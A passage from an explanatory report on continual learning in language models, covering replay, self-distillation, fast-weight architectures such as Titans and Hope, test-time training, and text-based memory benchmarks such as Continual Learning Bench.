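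Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method takes about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning and four times as long. A lab short of chips could probably still use the method, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny share of the compute used for pre-training. A more serious limit is that the method struggled to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, which requires a large change in how the model writes. Some forgetting also remained, and student models sometimes picked up odd habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text.

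*iSDFT* (2026) argues that plain self-distillation maximally favours plasticity because it treats the teacher as the complete solution at every step. It proposes letting developers set how far the student moves towards the teacher.

### Replay without stored data

A language model can write text that resembles its own training data, so it can supply the examples for replay. Before training on a new task, Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and have it generate text. They then minimise

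L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

where L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on the generated text have moved from those of the frozen copy. By default, each batch of replay text is a quarter of the size of the batch of new text, so replay adds roughly a quarter to the training compute, plus the compute for generating the text and running the frozen copy.

The team first tested this on a model with 2 million parameters that learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers while keeping only the last three digits of the result. Without replay, the model completely lost each skill as it learned later ones, but with self-generated replay it learned all four tasks without forgetting any.

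In a more realistic test, the team taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, to a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Llama's training data isn't public, and the model had already been trained to act as an assistant, so it was not obvious how to get suitable text from it. The team gave it only the marker for the start of a document, and it produced scientific abstracts, stories and computer code much like ordinary training text. With replay, the model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

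The effect of replay depended on the loss used. Training Llama to predict text from another model's training data in the usual way made it forget more than no replay at all, perhaps because the unfamiliar text acted as one more new task. Penalising changes in Llama's predictions on the same text worked as well as replaying text that Llama had generated.

Replay can't prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. A model of that size was trained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and then fine-tuned on Spanish. Even with replay, its English got worse as its Spanish improved. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish with no loss of English.

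This may make it hardest to keep updating the small models that developers train on extra text to reduce running costs, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects forgetting. A lower rate causes less forgetting, but training at a tenth of the rate takes roughly ten times as many steps to learn the same material. With replay, the team could train quickly at a high rate without much forgetting, so replay may save more compute than it uses.

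### Losing the ability to learn

Even a network that forgets nothing can become worse at learning new tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks were about equally hard, but accuracy on new ones fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, and others became redundant.

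Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. It regularly replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the output until training changes them. The algorithm also protects new units from replacement for a while. With this method, the network kept learning well throughout the series.

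Continual backpropagation mainly preserves a network's ability to learn, so it only partly addresses forgetting. It could even erase a unit that matters for a skill the network hasn't used recently.

Dohare's team tested image classifiers and simulated robots, not language models. Marek and colleagues mention loss of plasticity only as a possible problem for longer sequences of tasks, but they cite work by Springer and colleagues in which language models became harder to fine-tune the longer they were pre-trained. The cause could be lost plasticity, a lack of spare capacity or both.

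### How far the tests are from learning on the job

The table compares the main language-model experiments. A drop "from peak" is the average fall from the best score on each earlier task.

| Method | Parameters | New tasks in sequence | Result on new tasks | Effect on older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 3 billion | 4 | Average fell from 26% to 20% | 42 points down from peak |
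| Fine-tuning with described procedures | 3 billion | 4 | Average fell from 26% to 25% | 7 points down from peak |
| Reinforcement learning, separate tasks | 3 billion | 1 | As good as fine-tuning | Almost unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning, agent tasks | 3 billion | 3 | Average rose from 39% to 73% | 1.5 points down from peak |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion | 3 | Improved on all three | Little loss |
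| Self-generated replay, digit tasks | 2 million | 4 | Learned all four | No loss |
| Self-generated replay, Verilog | 1 billion | 1 | Improved | Almost no loss |

These sequences are short. Even the 15 tasks in *CRAFT* are few compared with the 2,000 over which Dohare's classifier lost its plasticity. A small loss at each step could add up. If each update erased 1 per cent of what remained of an old skill, a model would have lost about 14 per cent of the skill after 15 updates and 97 per cent after a year of daily updates. Real losses may not compound like this, but a test with three tasks couldn't show whether they do.

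The models in these experiments also get much clearer instruction than a job would provide. Researchers chose the tasks, decided when each began, and supplied either expert answers or an automatic check. The human editor in Patel's example has to work out what to practise without any of this help. Shenfeld and colleagues list noisy examples and user conversations as future work.

None of the self-distillation or replay experiments used models larger than 14 billion parameters, and the evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. A larger model needs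 less text to reach a given loss, so it has more spare capacity. Large models trained on enormous amounts of text may not show the same benefit.

The tests of old abilities are narrow too. They mostly cover general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, not whether a model still refuses harmful requests. But Hou and colleagues report that sequential training on the TRACE benchmark weakened models' safety training as well as their general ability. A lab that updated a model every day would have to repeat its safety tests just as often.

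Bing Liu's criticism of Nested Learning, the Google research behind the Hope architecture, also applies to all of these methods. By his standard, a system would have to find its own problems and training data, so replay and self-distillation solve only the last step, storing a lesson that someone has already prepared. That would still be valuable to a company that collects its users' corrections and updates a shared model every few weeks. But an assistant that learned one person's preferences over six months would also have to decide which experiences were worth learning from, and none of these methods attempts that.

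## Architectures that change their weights while in use

Fine-tuning, replay and self-distillation happen in a separate training stage, after someone has collected the material to learn from. Some researchers are instead building models whose weights change as they read. Most weights stay fixed or change slowly and hold general knowledge, while a small part changes quickly and holds what the model has read recently.

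The idea of such "fast weights" dates from the 1980s, and much of the recent interest comes from the amount of computation that long contexts require. In an ordinary Transformer, attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A fixed-size set of fast weights keeps that computation constant, but it has to compress the earlier text and so loses detail.

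### One update of the Titans memory

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a Google design that combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a memory module, a small neural network that keeps training while the model is in use. For each token, the system does the following:

1. Fixed layers turn the token into a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers. The key works like a label, and the value is the content to store under it.
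2. The memory M tries to predict the value from the key. Its error is ‖M(k) − v‖².
3. The system calculates the gradient of that error, which shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce it. A large gradient means that the token was surprising.
4. The system updates the memory:

S_new = η × S_old − θ × gradient

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

5. When a later token arrives, another fixed layer turns it into a query q, and the memory returns M(q). Looking something up doesn't change the weights.

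Here θ sets the step size, η sets how much of the previous change carries over (momentum), and α sets how much of the old memory fades (decay), with an α close to 1 erasing almost all of it. The model computes all three from the input.

Suppose the memory is a single number, currently 1, and its prediction is that number times the key. A token arrives with a key of 1 and a value of 3, so the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4. If θ is 0.25, η is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the previous change was 0.4, then S_new is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and M_new is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. A query of 1 would now return 2.1 instead of 1, which is closer to the token's value of 3.

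Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because people remember what follows a surprising moment as well as the moment itself. The formula doesn't quite reproduce this, since the carried-over term repeats the earlier change and contains nothing about the new token. Even so, removing momentum lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7 to 87.1 per cent, and removing decay lowered it to 85.6.

The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters. The two best versions averaged 52.5 per cent on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6 per cent for a Transformer of the same size.

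In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design on a small scale. Google had not released its code at the time. Adding the memory raised their score for film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established system scored slightly higher. They also froze the rest of the model and kept training the memory on news articles. Performance barely changed over 50 passes and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. However, their texts were at most 512 tokens long, and Google designed Titans for far longer ones.

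Even a successful update usually doesn't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related memory, notes that typically no learning or skill carries over to a new context after the system clears the memory. In that respect, Titans is closer to in-context learning than to an employee's improvement over months.

### Parts that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues), which Google published in November 2025, is partly an attempt to make such memories last longer. The paper describes a Transformer as having only two speeds, since attention responds to every token and the layers that store knowledge never change after training. Its Hope model adds speeds in between, with a chain of blocks that each update after a set number of tokens.

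For example, three blocks might update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, so over a text of 8,192 tokens they would change 16 times, four times and once. Each block adds up its gradients between updates and applies them together. If new text overwrites something in the fastest block, a slower one may still store it. The blocks' starting weights are also trained together, so the fastest block can recover knowledge it has lost.

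Hope puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. The layers that produce keys and values are fixed during use in Titans, but in Hope these layers and the parts that set the learning rate and the decay are small memories that update too.

### What Hope's tests measured

Google trained two versions of Hope from scratch, one with 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The baselines included a Transformer, Titans and several recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. At the larger size, Hope averaged 58.0 per cent on common-sense tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for the Transformer. These tests show that Hope is a good small language model, but they don't measure learning after training.

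Other tests hid facts in long texts and asked for them back. The table gives accuracy on texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Hidden item | Hope | Titans | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 100% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Number | 78.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Long random identifier | 24.8% | 21.2% | 40.8% |
| One of several similar lines | 14.8% | 8.2% | 61.4% |

Hope beat the other models without attention, but the Transformer was much better at the harder kinds of exact recall. A version of Hope with full attention did about as well as the Transformer on these tests, so the extra update speeds added little there. On another benchmark, which spreads the facts needed for an answer across a very long document, Hope still worked at 10 million tokens, but only after fine-tuning for the task.

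Two experiments came closer to testing new skills. In the first, Behrouz and colleagues modified Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters so that their knowledge-storing layers updated at different speeds, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models had to sort customer requests and encyclopedia entries into categories that arrived in stages. They outperformed elastic weight consolidation, as well as a method with a separate learner and the same Llama models using only in-context learning.

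In the second, a model learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language alone but almost completely failed when the model learned both in sequence. With three extra memory levels, Hope nearly matched the scores in-context learning had achieved on each language separately.

This is evidence that Hope can learn something new without losing what it had just learned. But the test involved only two languages and used material that researchers had selected. As Transformer notes, Google didn't test whether Hope could pick up skills in real-world settings. In the same article, the roboticist Chris Paxton called Hope "far from use on anything more than toy tasks" because of its size. The converted Llama models weaken that objection slightly, though they are still far smaller than frontier models.

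Ali Behrouz, the lead author, is cautious too. When an investor asked how far the work goes towards continual learning, he replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that". No other team appears to have published a replication of Hope's results in 2026.

### Training on the text in front of the model

Test-time training is the general name for training a model on the input it is currently handling. The strongest long-context results come from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model is nearly an ordinary Transformer, except that attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. It reads a long text in batches of about 1,000 tokens, predicts each next token, and then takes a gradient step on its errors:

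W_new = W_old − η × (average gradient over the batch)

This time η is the learning rate. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a fixed layer that preserves older knowledge. By the end of a 128,000-token text, the model has updated these layers about 128 times.

Updating a finished model's weights this way helps very little, because ordinary training optimizes weights to work well without further changes. Tandon and colleagues instead train the starting weights to work well after the updates. During training, the system runs the updates on each text, measures the loss along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce it.

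In a model with 3 billion parameters, the method had a lower loss than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. A model with the same short attention window and no updates fell further behind as texts got longer, so the updates must have carried useful information forward. However, most of the advantage over full attention came early in each text, some of it before the first update. Tandon and colleagues think this is because the starting weights only have to suit the first batch of text, while fixed weights have to suit everything that might follow.

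The computation per token stays constant, whereas with full attention it keeps rising as the text gets longer. At the last token of a 128,000-token text, full attention covers 16 times as many earlier tokens as the short window does. The gradient steps and other layers use up part of that saving. On an Nvidia H100, the model read a text of that length 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention.

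Training is slow. On 8,000-token texts, it ran 3.4 times slower than ordinary training, and most pre-training uses short texts like these. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could hardly accept that slowdown for a frontier model. Tandon and colleagues propose converting an already trained Transformer instead, but they hadn't yet tried it. *Nested Learning*'s conversion of Llama suggests that something similar can work.

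The model was very poor at exact recall. At 128,000 tokens, it found a hidden passkey 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for full attention. Its attention window covers about 6 per cent of a text that long, and scores at shorter lengths follow the same pattern (24 per cent at 32,000 tokens, where the window covers a quarter of the text). The model apparently found the passkey only when it was still inside the window. The updates improved its general predictions but preserved almost none of the arbitrary details, which would be a serious problem for an assistant that has to remember an account number.

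Work from 2026 tries to fix some of these weaknesses. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) argues that frequent small updates use chips too inefficiently for heavily used language models, and that matching keys to values, as Titans does, may not help a model predict the next word. According to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), newer methods can add fast weights to selected layers of an existing language model. *Universal Test-Time Training* (October 2026) warns that lower average loss does not necessarily mean better retrieval. Its language experiments used models with 124 million and 760 million parameters, so some research on these designs was still at the scale of the original Titans.

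Gated DeltaNet, a simpler recurrent design, has been tested at larger scale in the Kimi Linear model. Tandon and colleagues show that it belongs to the same broad family. Its fast part is a table of numbers instead of a neural network, so it takes much less compute to update but is more limited in what it can store.

Test-time training can also improve a skill temporarily. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them before attempting the original. This method was possible because a computer can check formal proofs.

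### Serving a different model to every user

If a model's weight changes lasted beyond one conversation, each user would eventually have a different model. In the 760-million-parameter version of Tandon's model, 88 million weights change during use. At two bytes each, they would take up 176 megabytes per user, or 176 terabytes for a million users. A 70-billion-parameter model with the same proportion of changing weights would need about 16 gigabytes per user.

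Ordinary models also store private data for each user during a conversation, because attention keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. In a 70-billion-parameter model built like Llama 3, 16 gigabytes would hold the keys and values of nearly 50,000 tokens. Private weights would therefore take up about as much memory as a long document, which is practical for some customers but a lot for a user who asks one short question.

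Separate weights for each user would also make it harder to serve many people at once. When a chip generates text for 100 people, it can read the weights they share from memory once per step, but it would have to read 100 sets of private weights. Changing fewer weights would reduce the extra reading, but Tandon and colleagues found that when they updated only one or three of their model's 24 layers, it could not match full attention on long texts.

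A user's private weights would also work only with the model they came from. When the lab released a better model, it would need the original conversations, or a good summary of them, to train the new model on what the old one had learned from the user.

Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in IBM Think that companies trust a fixed model partly because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today". He says a model that behaves differently for each user creates security and consistency problems. A developer might not be able to reproduce a fault that a customer reports without that customer's weights.

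### Undoing a bad update

A user will sometimes teach a model something false, by mistake or on purpose. If the system resets the weights after each conversation, the error disappears along with everything else the model learned from the user. If the changes persist, the developer needs a way to remove the error and keep the rest.

Subtracting the bad update doesn't work, because later updates depend on it. Without momentum or decay, each input moves the one-number memory from earlier halfway to the target. If the memory starts at 0, a false statement with a target of 8 moves it to 4, and a true one with a target of 2 then moves it to 3. Subtracting the first change of 4 would leave −1, but a memory that had received only the true statement would be at 1.

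The reliable way to undo an error is to restore a copy saved before it and repeat all the later training without it. The company would have to store old copies and users' conversations, and pay for that training twice. It could instead restore the old copy and lose everything learned since, which might be reasonable after a day but not after six months.

Someone also has to notice the error and find its source. Bing Liu told Transformer that a model with several learning systems running in parallel can become "really hard to control", because nobody knows which part caused a failure. Hope's slower blocks could make this worse, since they would protect a false belief from being overwritten just as they protect useful knowledge.

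## Whether notes and long contexts can stand in for learning

Released systems mostly store new experience as text outside the weights. If an assistant keeps what it learns about a user in a text file, its developer can undo a mistake by deleting a line. The file also keeps working when the lab releases a better model, while weights trained for that user would not. But text helps only if the system records the right things, finds them again and acts on them, and agents in recent tests often failed at one of these steps.

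### What released systems do

The simplest method is to keep everything in context. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, accepts up to a million tokens of input, according to *Behold Mythos!*. When a long job exceeds the context window, programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex replace its earlier part with a summary. Retrieval systems such as Mem0 extract short memories at each step and later search for the most relevant ones.

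Other systems let the model write its own notes and read them in later sessions. Fable 5 can do this, and according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki, Anthropic advises giving the model a file with one lesson per entry. An agent can also save a skill, a written procedure or piece of working code, for later use. Hou and colleagues describe this as a recent shift. Retrieval once meant searching documents that someone else had written, and developers chose an agent's tools in advance, but agents now add their own documents and tools.

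### Two questions about one database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately obscure names, such as vrf for the column that records whether a review is verified. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent answers 40 questions in a row and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each.

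Suppose the first question is about the average price of electronics with verified reviews. The agent spends eight queries finding the right database table, working out what "vrf" means and noticing that the prices are in cents. The second question is how that average compares with the average for books. The table below shows what each kind of memory might contribute.

| Memory | What the agent has for the second question | What could go wrong |
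|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | It repeats the same eight queries |
| Full history | Every earlier query and result | The history gets longer with every question |
| Summary | The table names and the meaning of vrf | The summary omits the cents, so electronics look 100 times too expensive |
| Retrieval | The stored memories that best match the question | A search for book prices misses the memory about electronics |
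| Notes | "Electronics prices are in cents" | The note becomes false if the database changes |
| Saved skill | A working query that converts the prices | It helps only with similar questions |

Programming agents often work as described in the first row. In *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lead author Parth Asawa says an agent may run 60 commands at the start of every session just to find its way around the same code.

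None of these memories makes the agent better at exploring databases in general. It could write a rule, such as "check the units before comparing prices", that would help with other databases too. But a data engineer who has worked with fifty databases has also become quicker at noticing when something looks wrong, and that skill is much harder to write down.

### The case for relying on text

Written memory can improve a model whose weights never change. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, showed this early on in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment where agents do jobs such as growing a plant. When agents repeated a task, CLIN beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned by writing reflections, by 23 percentage points. Some of what CLIN wrote down also helped in new situations, raising its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.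 Updating the memory there added another 17 and 7 points, respectively.

Giving a model facts in its context may work as well as training it on them. When Shenfeld's team tested a model on the natural disasters of 2025, it answered slightly better with the right article in its context than after training on the articles. Many jobs involve a lot of factual knowledge, such as where files are and what a client has already rejected.

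Models may also get better at using text without any new method, as Nathan Lambert's forecast about scaling implies. Asawa thinks changing the weights will eventually work better, but even he told Snorkel AI that he expected the worst failures of context-based systems to disappear during 2026.

### The case against

Notes preserve facts better than they preserve skills. A file can record that a client dislikes jargon, but it is harder to describe which words this client would count as jargon. Saved skills help when a procedure can be written as steps or code. They would help much less with Patel's example of recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides.

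Asawa argues for changing the weights because they affect everything the model does next, including what it tries and how it interprets the results. A note affects the model only when it is in the context and the model pays attention to it. Asawa works on weight-changing methods himself, and he admits that researchers don't yet know all the ways they fail.

Rewriting notes can destroy the information in them. jc-aiwiki describes a case in which a single rewrite cut stored notes from about 18,000 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent. A system that keeps summarising its own summaries risks losing information this way each time.

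Keeping the full history avoids the loss, but the system has to process it again for each task. Suppose every task adds 20,000 tokens. The fiftieth task would start with 980,000 tokens of history, which nearly fills Fable 5's context window. Over 50 tasks, processing the history just once per task would take 24.5 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for a notes file of 1,000 tokens. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the history would cost $245 and the notes 50 cents.

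Labs can reduce the compute needed to reread a history by caching, which means saving the calculations for text the model has already processed. Without caching, a single training pass over the history would use less compute than reading it four times, because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading it. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, so it would use less compute than reading the history eight times.

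### Better from the start or better with experience

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything, because a more capable model would do well even with no memory. Continual Learning Bench therefore runs every system twice. In one run the system keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts each problem afresh. The gain is

gain = reward with experience − reward without it

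In the database task, the reward is the share of the 15 queries that the agent didn't need. Suppose agent A needs four queries for every question, whether or not it has a memory. Agent B needs 12 for every question without a memory, but with one it needs 12 for the first question, then 8, 3 and 1 for the next three.

| Agent | Average queries, no memory | Average queries, with memory | Reward, no memory | Reward, with memory | Gain |
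|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A has the higher reward, but only B learned. To compare tasks with different scoring, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (reward with − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If the maximum is 1, B's normalised gain is 0.40/0.80, or 50 per cent.

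Which agent is more useful depends on how long the job lasts. If there were four more questions and B needed one query for each, its average reward would rise to 0.77 and overtake A's. A short test therefore favours the agent that starts stronger. Gain matters to Patel's argument for the same reason, because his human editor might begin no better than a model and still be much more useful after six months.

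Gain can also mislead, because a system can show a large gain by doing very badly without its memory. In the real database task, the top-ranked system's reward without memory often fell to zero, and its gain came largely from avoiding those failures rather than from steady improvement.

### How the systems scored

The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences. Besides querying the database, agents fix bugs in one codebase, track radio transmitters, forecast furniture sales, estimate survival in medical studies and play poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. Asawa (2026) explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that a series of mathematics contest problems wouldn't have worked, because solving one doesn't necessarily help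 with the next. Even a perfect learner might not improve.

The next table gives results for 10 of the 12 systems. A reward of zero means the system did only as well as GPT-5.4 with no memory, and the maximum is 100 per cent. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
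| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 (retrieval) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.6 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.6 |
| ACE (an evolving playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
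| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.2 |

The last row shows the difference between capability and learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with experience, but even with its full history it did worse than GPT-5.4 did with no memory.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but it beat notes with only two of the three models tested. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes cost slightly less than the full history and scored somewhat higher on both reward (−0.2 per cent) and gain (9.4 per cent). The case against ACE is clearer, since with GPT-5.4 it cost 3.4 times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much. (Snorkel AI reports eight times the cost for a third of the gain, but seems to compare ACE with the cheapest system on cost and the best system on gain.) Mem0, however, matched the full history on both gain and cost with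 GPT-5.4, and the differences among the top four systems are within the margins of error.

These sequences have at most 120 problems, which is short enough to suit a full history, and Asawa doesn't expect the result to hold indefinitely. Notes were hundreds of times cheaper to read in the 50-task example above, but on the benchmark they cut GPT-5.4's cost by only about a fifth and lost more than half of the gain.

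The best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement, but that figure makes the result look worse than it is, because no learner could reach 100 per cent. The radio task counts 13 channels from the start, but eight are almost entirely silent for the first 30 of the 90 scans, and a learner can't report channels it has never detected. Human scores would be a better standard, and Snorkel AI says on its *Continual Learning Bench* page that it is working on them for some of the tasks.

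The same page's leaderboard from late November 2026 has somewhat different figures. It lists Opus 4.7's reward as 18.3 per cent instead of 10.2, for example, but has the top three systems in the same order. It still includes only the original 12 systems, while the company's other leaderboards include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores are therefore for models from the first half of 2026 and probably understate what newer ones can do.

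### Beliefs that agents didn't revise

The systems often failed even when they had the right information. Halfway through the database task, a migration renames tables and changes data formats. Asawa told Snorkel AI that models struggled to accept that their earlier knowledge might be out of date, even after being told about the migration.

Another agent, working on the medical studies, had relevant definitions in its notepad. According to Asawa, it dismissed them as belonging to "a different study schema", although they applied. No evaluated system learned much from these studies, and most seemed to follow chance correlations in the data.

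In the sales task, an agent made the opposite mistake and revised its belief too readily. After feedback on one forecast, it concluded that the forecast was too high and lowered the next one. It then decided that the lower forecast was too low and returned to the original. To use made-up numbers, it tried 120, then 80, then 120 again instead of 100. The agent reacted to the latest feedback and ignored what the earlier feedback had ruled out.

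These failures count somewhat against the idea that text works for facts but not for skills. The layout of a codebase is plainly factual, yet the top-ranked system gained almost nothing on the codebase task and much more on sales forecasting, which requires judgement. For these models, deciding which evidence still applied seems to have been at least as hard as storing it. Changing the weights wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, since a model can also learn a false belief through training.

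Asawa and colleagues measured retention as the gain on the first problem after each change in the environment, when the agent has only older experience to use. They measured adaptation speed as the gain on later problems, before the next change. Sonnet 4.6 with notes retained the most, while the full-history systems and Claude Code adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain just after a change. A system that combined notes with a recent history might do better than either alone. The retention measure also depends on generalisation, because the agent has to work out how its old knowledge applies to the new conditions.

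### Whether experience helps with other tasks

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions by varying how much the tasks have in common. In the controlled sequences, an earlier task is designed to produce something that a later one needs, such as part of a program, a piece of evidence or a workflow. The naive sequences don't guarantee any overlap. The paper also tests agents on held-out tasks to see whether their experience generalises. The tasks cover coding, online research and reasoning about language.

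The controlled sequences showed clear differences in how well memory designs learned from new experience, but the naive sequences mostly didn't. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. An agent may apply an old lesson where it doesn't belong, so the team's own design, MemProbe, filters out unreliable experiences before storing the rest. Memory is therefore likely to be most useful in jobs where the same material keeps coming back, and a gain measured on closely related tasks is weak evidence that it would help an assistant whose work changes every day.

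Saved skills show a similar pattern. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents work through 100 related subtasks in each of five fields and can write or revise skill files after each one. Agents generally did better working through the subtasks in sequence than attempting each one independently, but the gain varied widely between models and fields.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 address weaknesses in such comparisons. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has an agent complete two basic tasks before each advanced one. The agent either keeps the whole record in context or writes a short summary of the skill, so the difference between the two scores shows what was lost in summarizing. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) controls how much feedback and how many chances to revise each system gets, because extra attempts could otherwise look like better memory.

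*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. Each task is a small machine-learning project in which an agent edits and runs code on a fixed budget. The benchmark measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it tries and how good its final result is. An agent that remembered which ideas had failed could avoid using compute on them again, which matters for labs that are short of chips.

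### Claude Fable 5 and longer use

Asawa told Snorkel AI that Anthropic used Continual Learning Bench when it released Fable 5. He said the company's researchers had Fable 5 manage its own context, and it outperformed Opus and Sonnet in the same role. One reason they gave was that it turned its experience into more general rules. Asawa gave no figures and didn't say whether Fable 5 had a higher gain or only a higher reward. Fable 5 is a more capable model, so it might have scored higher without learning more than the others.

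Anthropic's launch post omits the benchmark but describes a test that comes closer to measuring gain. The company had models play Slay the Spire, a card game, with and without files for keeping notes. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, which suggests that newer models make better use of written memory. However, the test covers only one game, and the post doesn't give the size of either improvement. Both could have been small, such as 3 points for Fable 5 and 1 for Opus 4.8.

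Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, still don't always consult their notes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists a case in which Mythos 5 risked disrupting a meeting because it hadn't checked its memory, which contained a solution.

None of these tests lasts as long as a job. *MetaClaw* (2026) goes further by simulating 44 workdays, with 934 questions in total. In the 30-day first part, files persist during each day and the agent receives corrections after each question. This could show whether an agent learns a workplace's rules over many sessions, but simulated users may be more consistent than real ones. Asawa wants to test whether systems learn an individual user's needs, but he doubts that current models can imitate users well enough.

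A trial with real people would avoid that problem. A company could give half of its staff an assistant with memory and the other half the same model without it, then compare their work each week. If the assistant improved with experience as Patel's human editor does, the gap between the groups would keep growing for months. If memory only saved people from repeating instructions, the gap would appear in the first few days and then stay about the same. The trial could also look for harm that tests done at release would miss. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out that such tests don't capture how a system's behaviour changes with experience. This applies even to a model with fixed weights if it has months of notes to act on.

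## Whether training on several modalities makes a model better

Continual learning changes what a model learns after release, while multimodal training adds images, sound or video to the text it learns from before release. A model needs multimodal training to read a screen or a chart, but researchers disagree about whether it also improves work that involves no images. A lab with limited compute would also want to know whether training on more text would help more.

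### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. The simplest way to represent an image is to cut it into square patches and multiply each patch's pixel values by a matrix of weights, which gives one token per patch. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 patches becomes 256 tokens. Most systems treat video as a series of still images. At one frame a second, an hour of video becomes about 920,000 tokens, nearly enough to fill a million-token context window.

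For sound, a program typically cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. The result is a grid of numbers that a network can process much like an image.

Many systems first pass the image through a vision encoder, a separate network that summarises what each patch shows. What an encoder preserves depends on how it was trained. SigLIP 2 was trained on images paired with captions, so its output mostly reflects what a picture is about. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to compress a picture so that a decoder can rebuild the pixels.

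### The main designs

In late fusion, developers usually connect the already trained encoder and language model with a small network called a projector, then train the combined system on images with text. This reuses two models that were expensive to train, but they learned from different data with different objectives.

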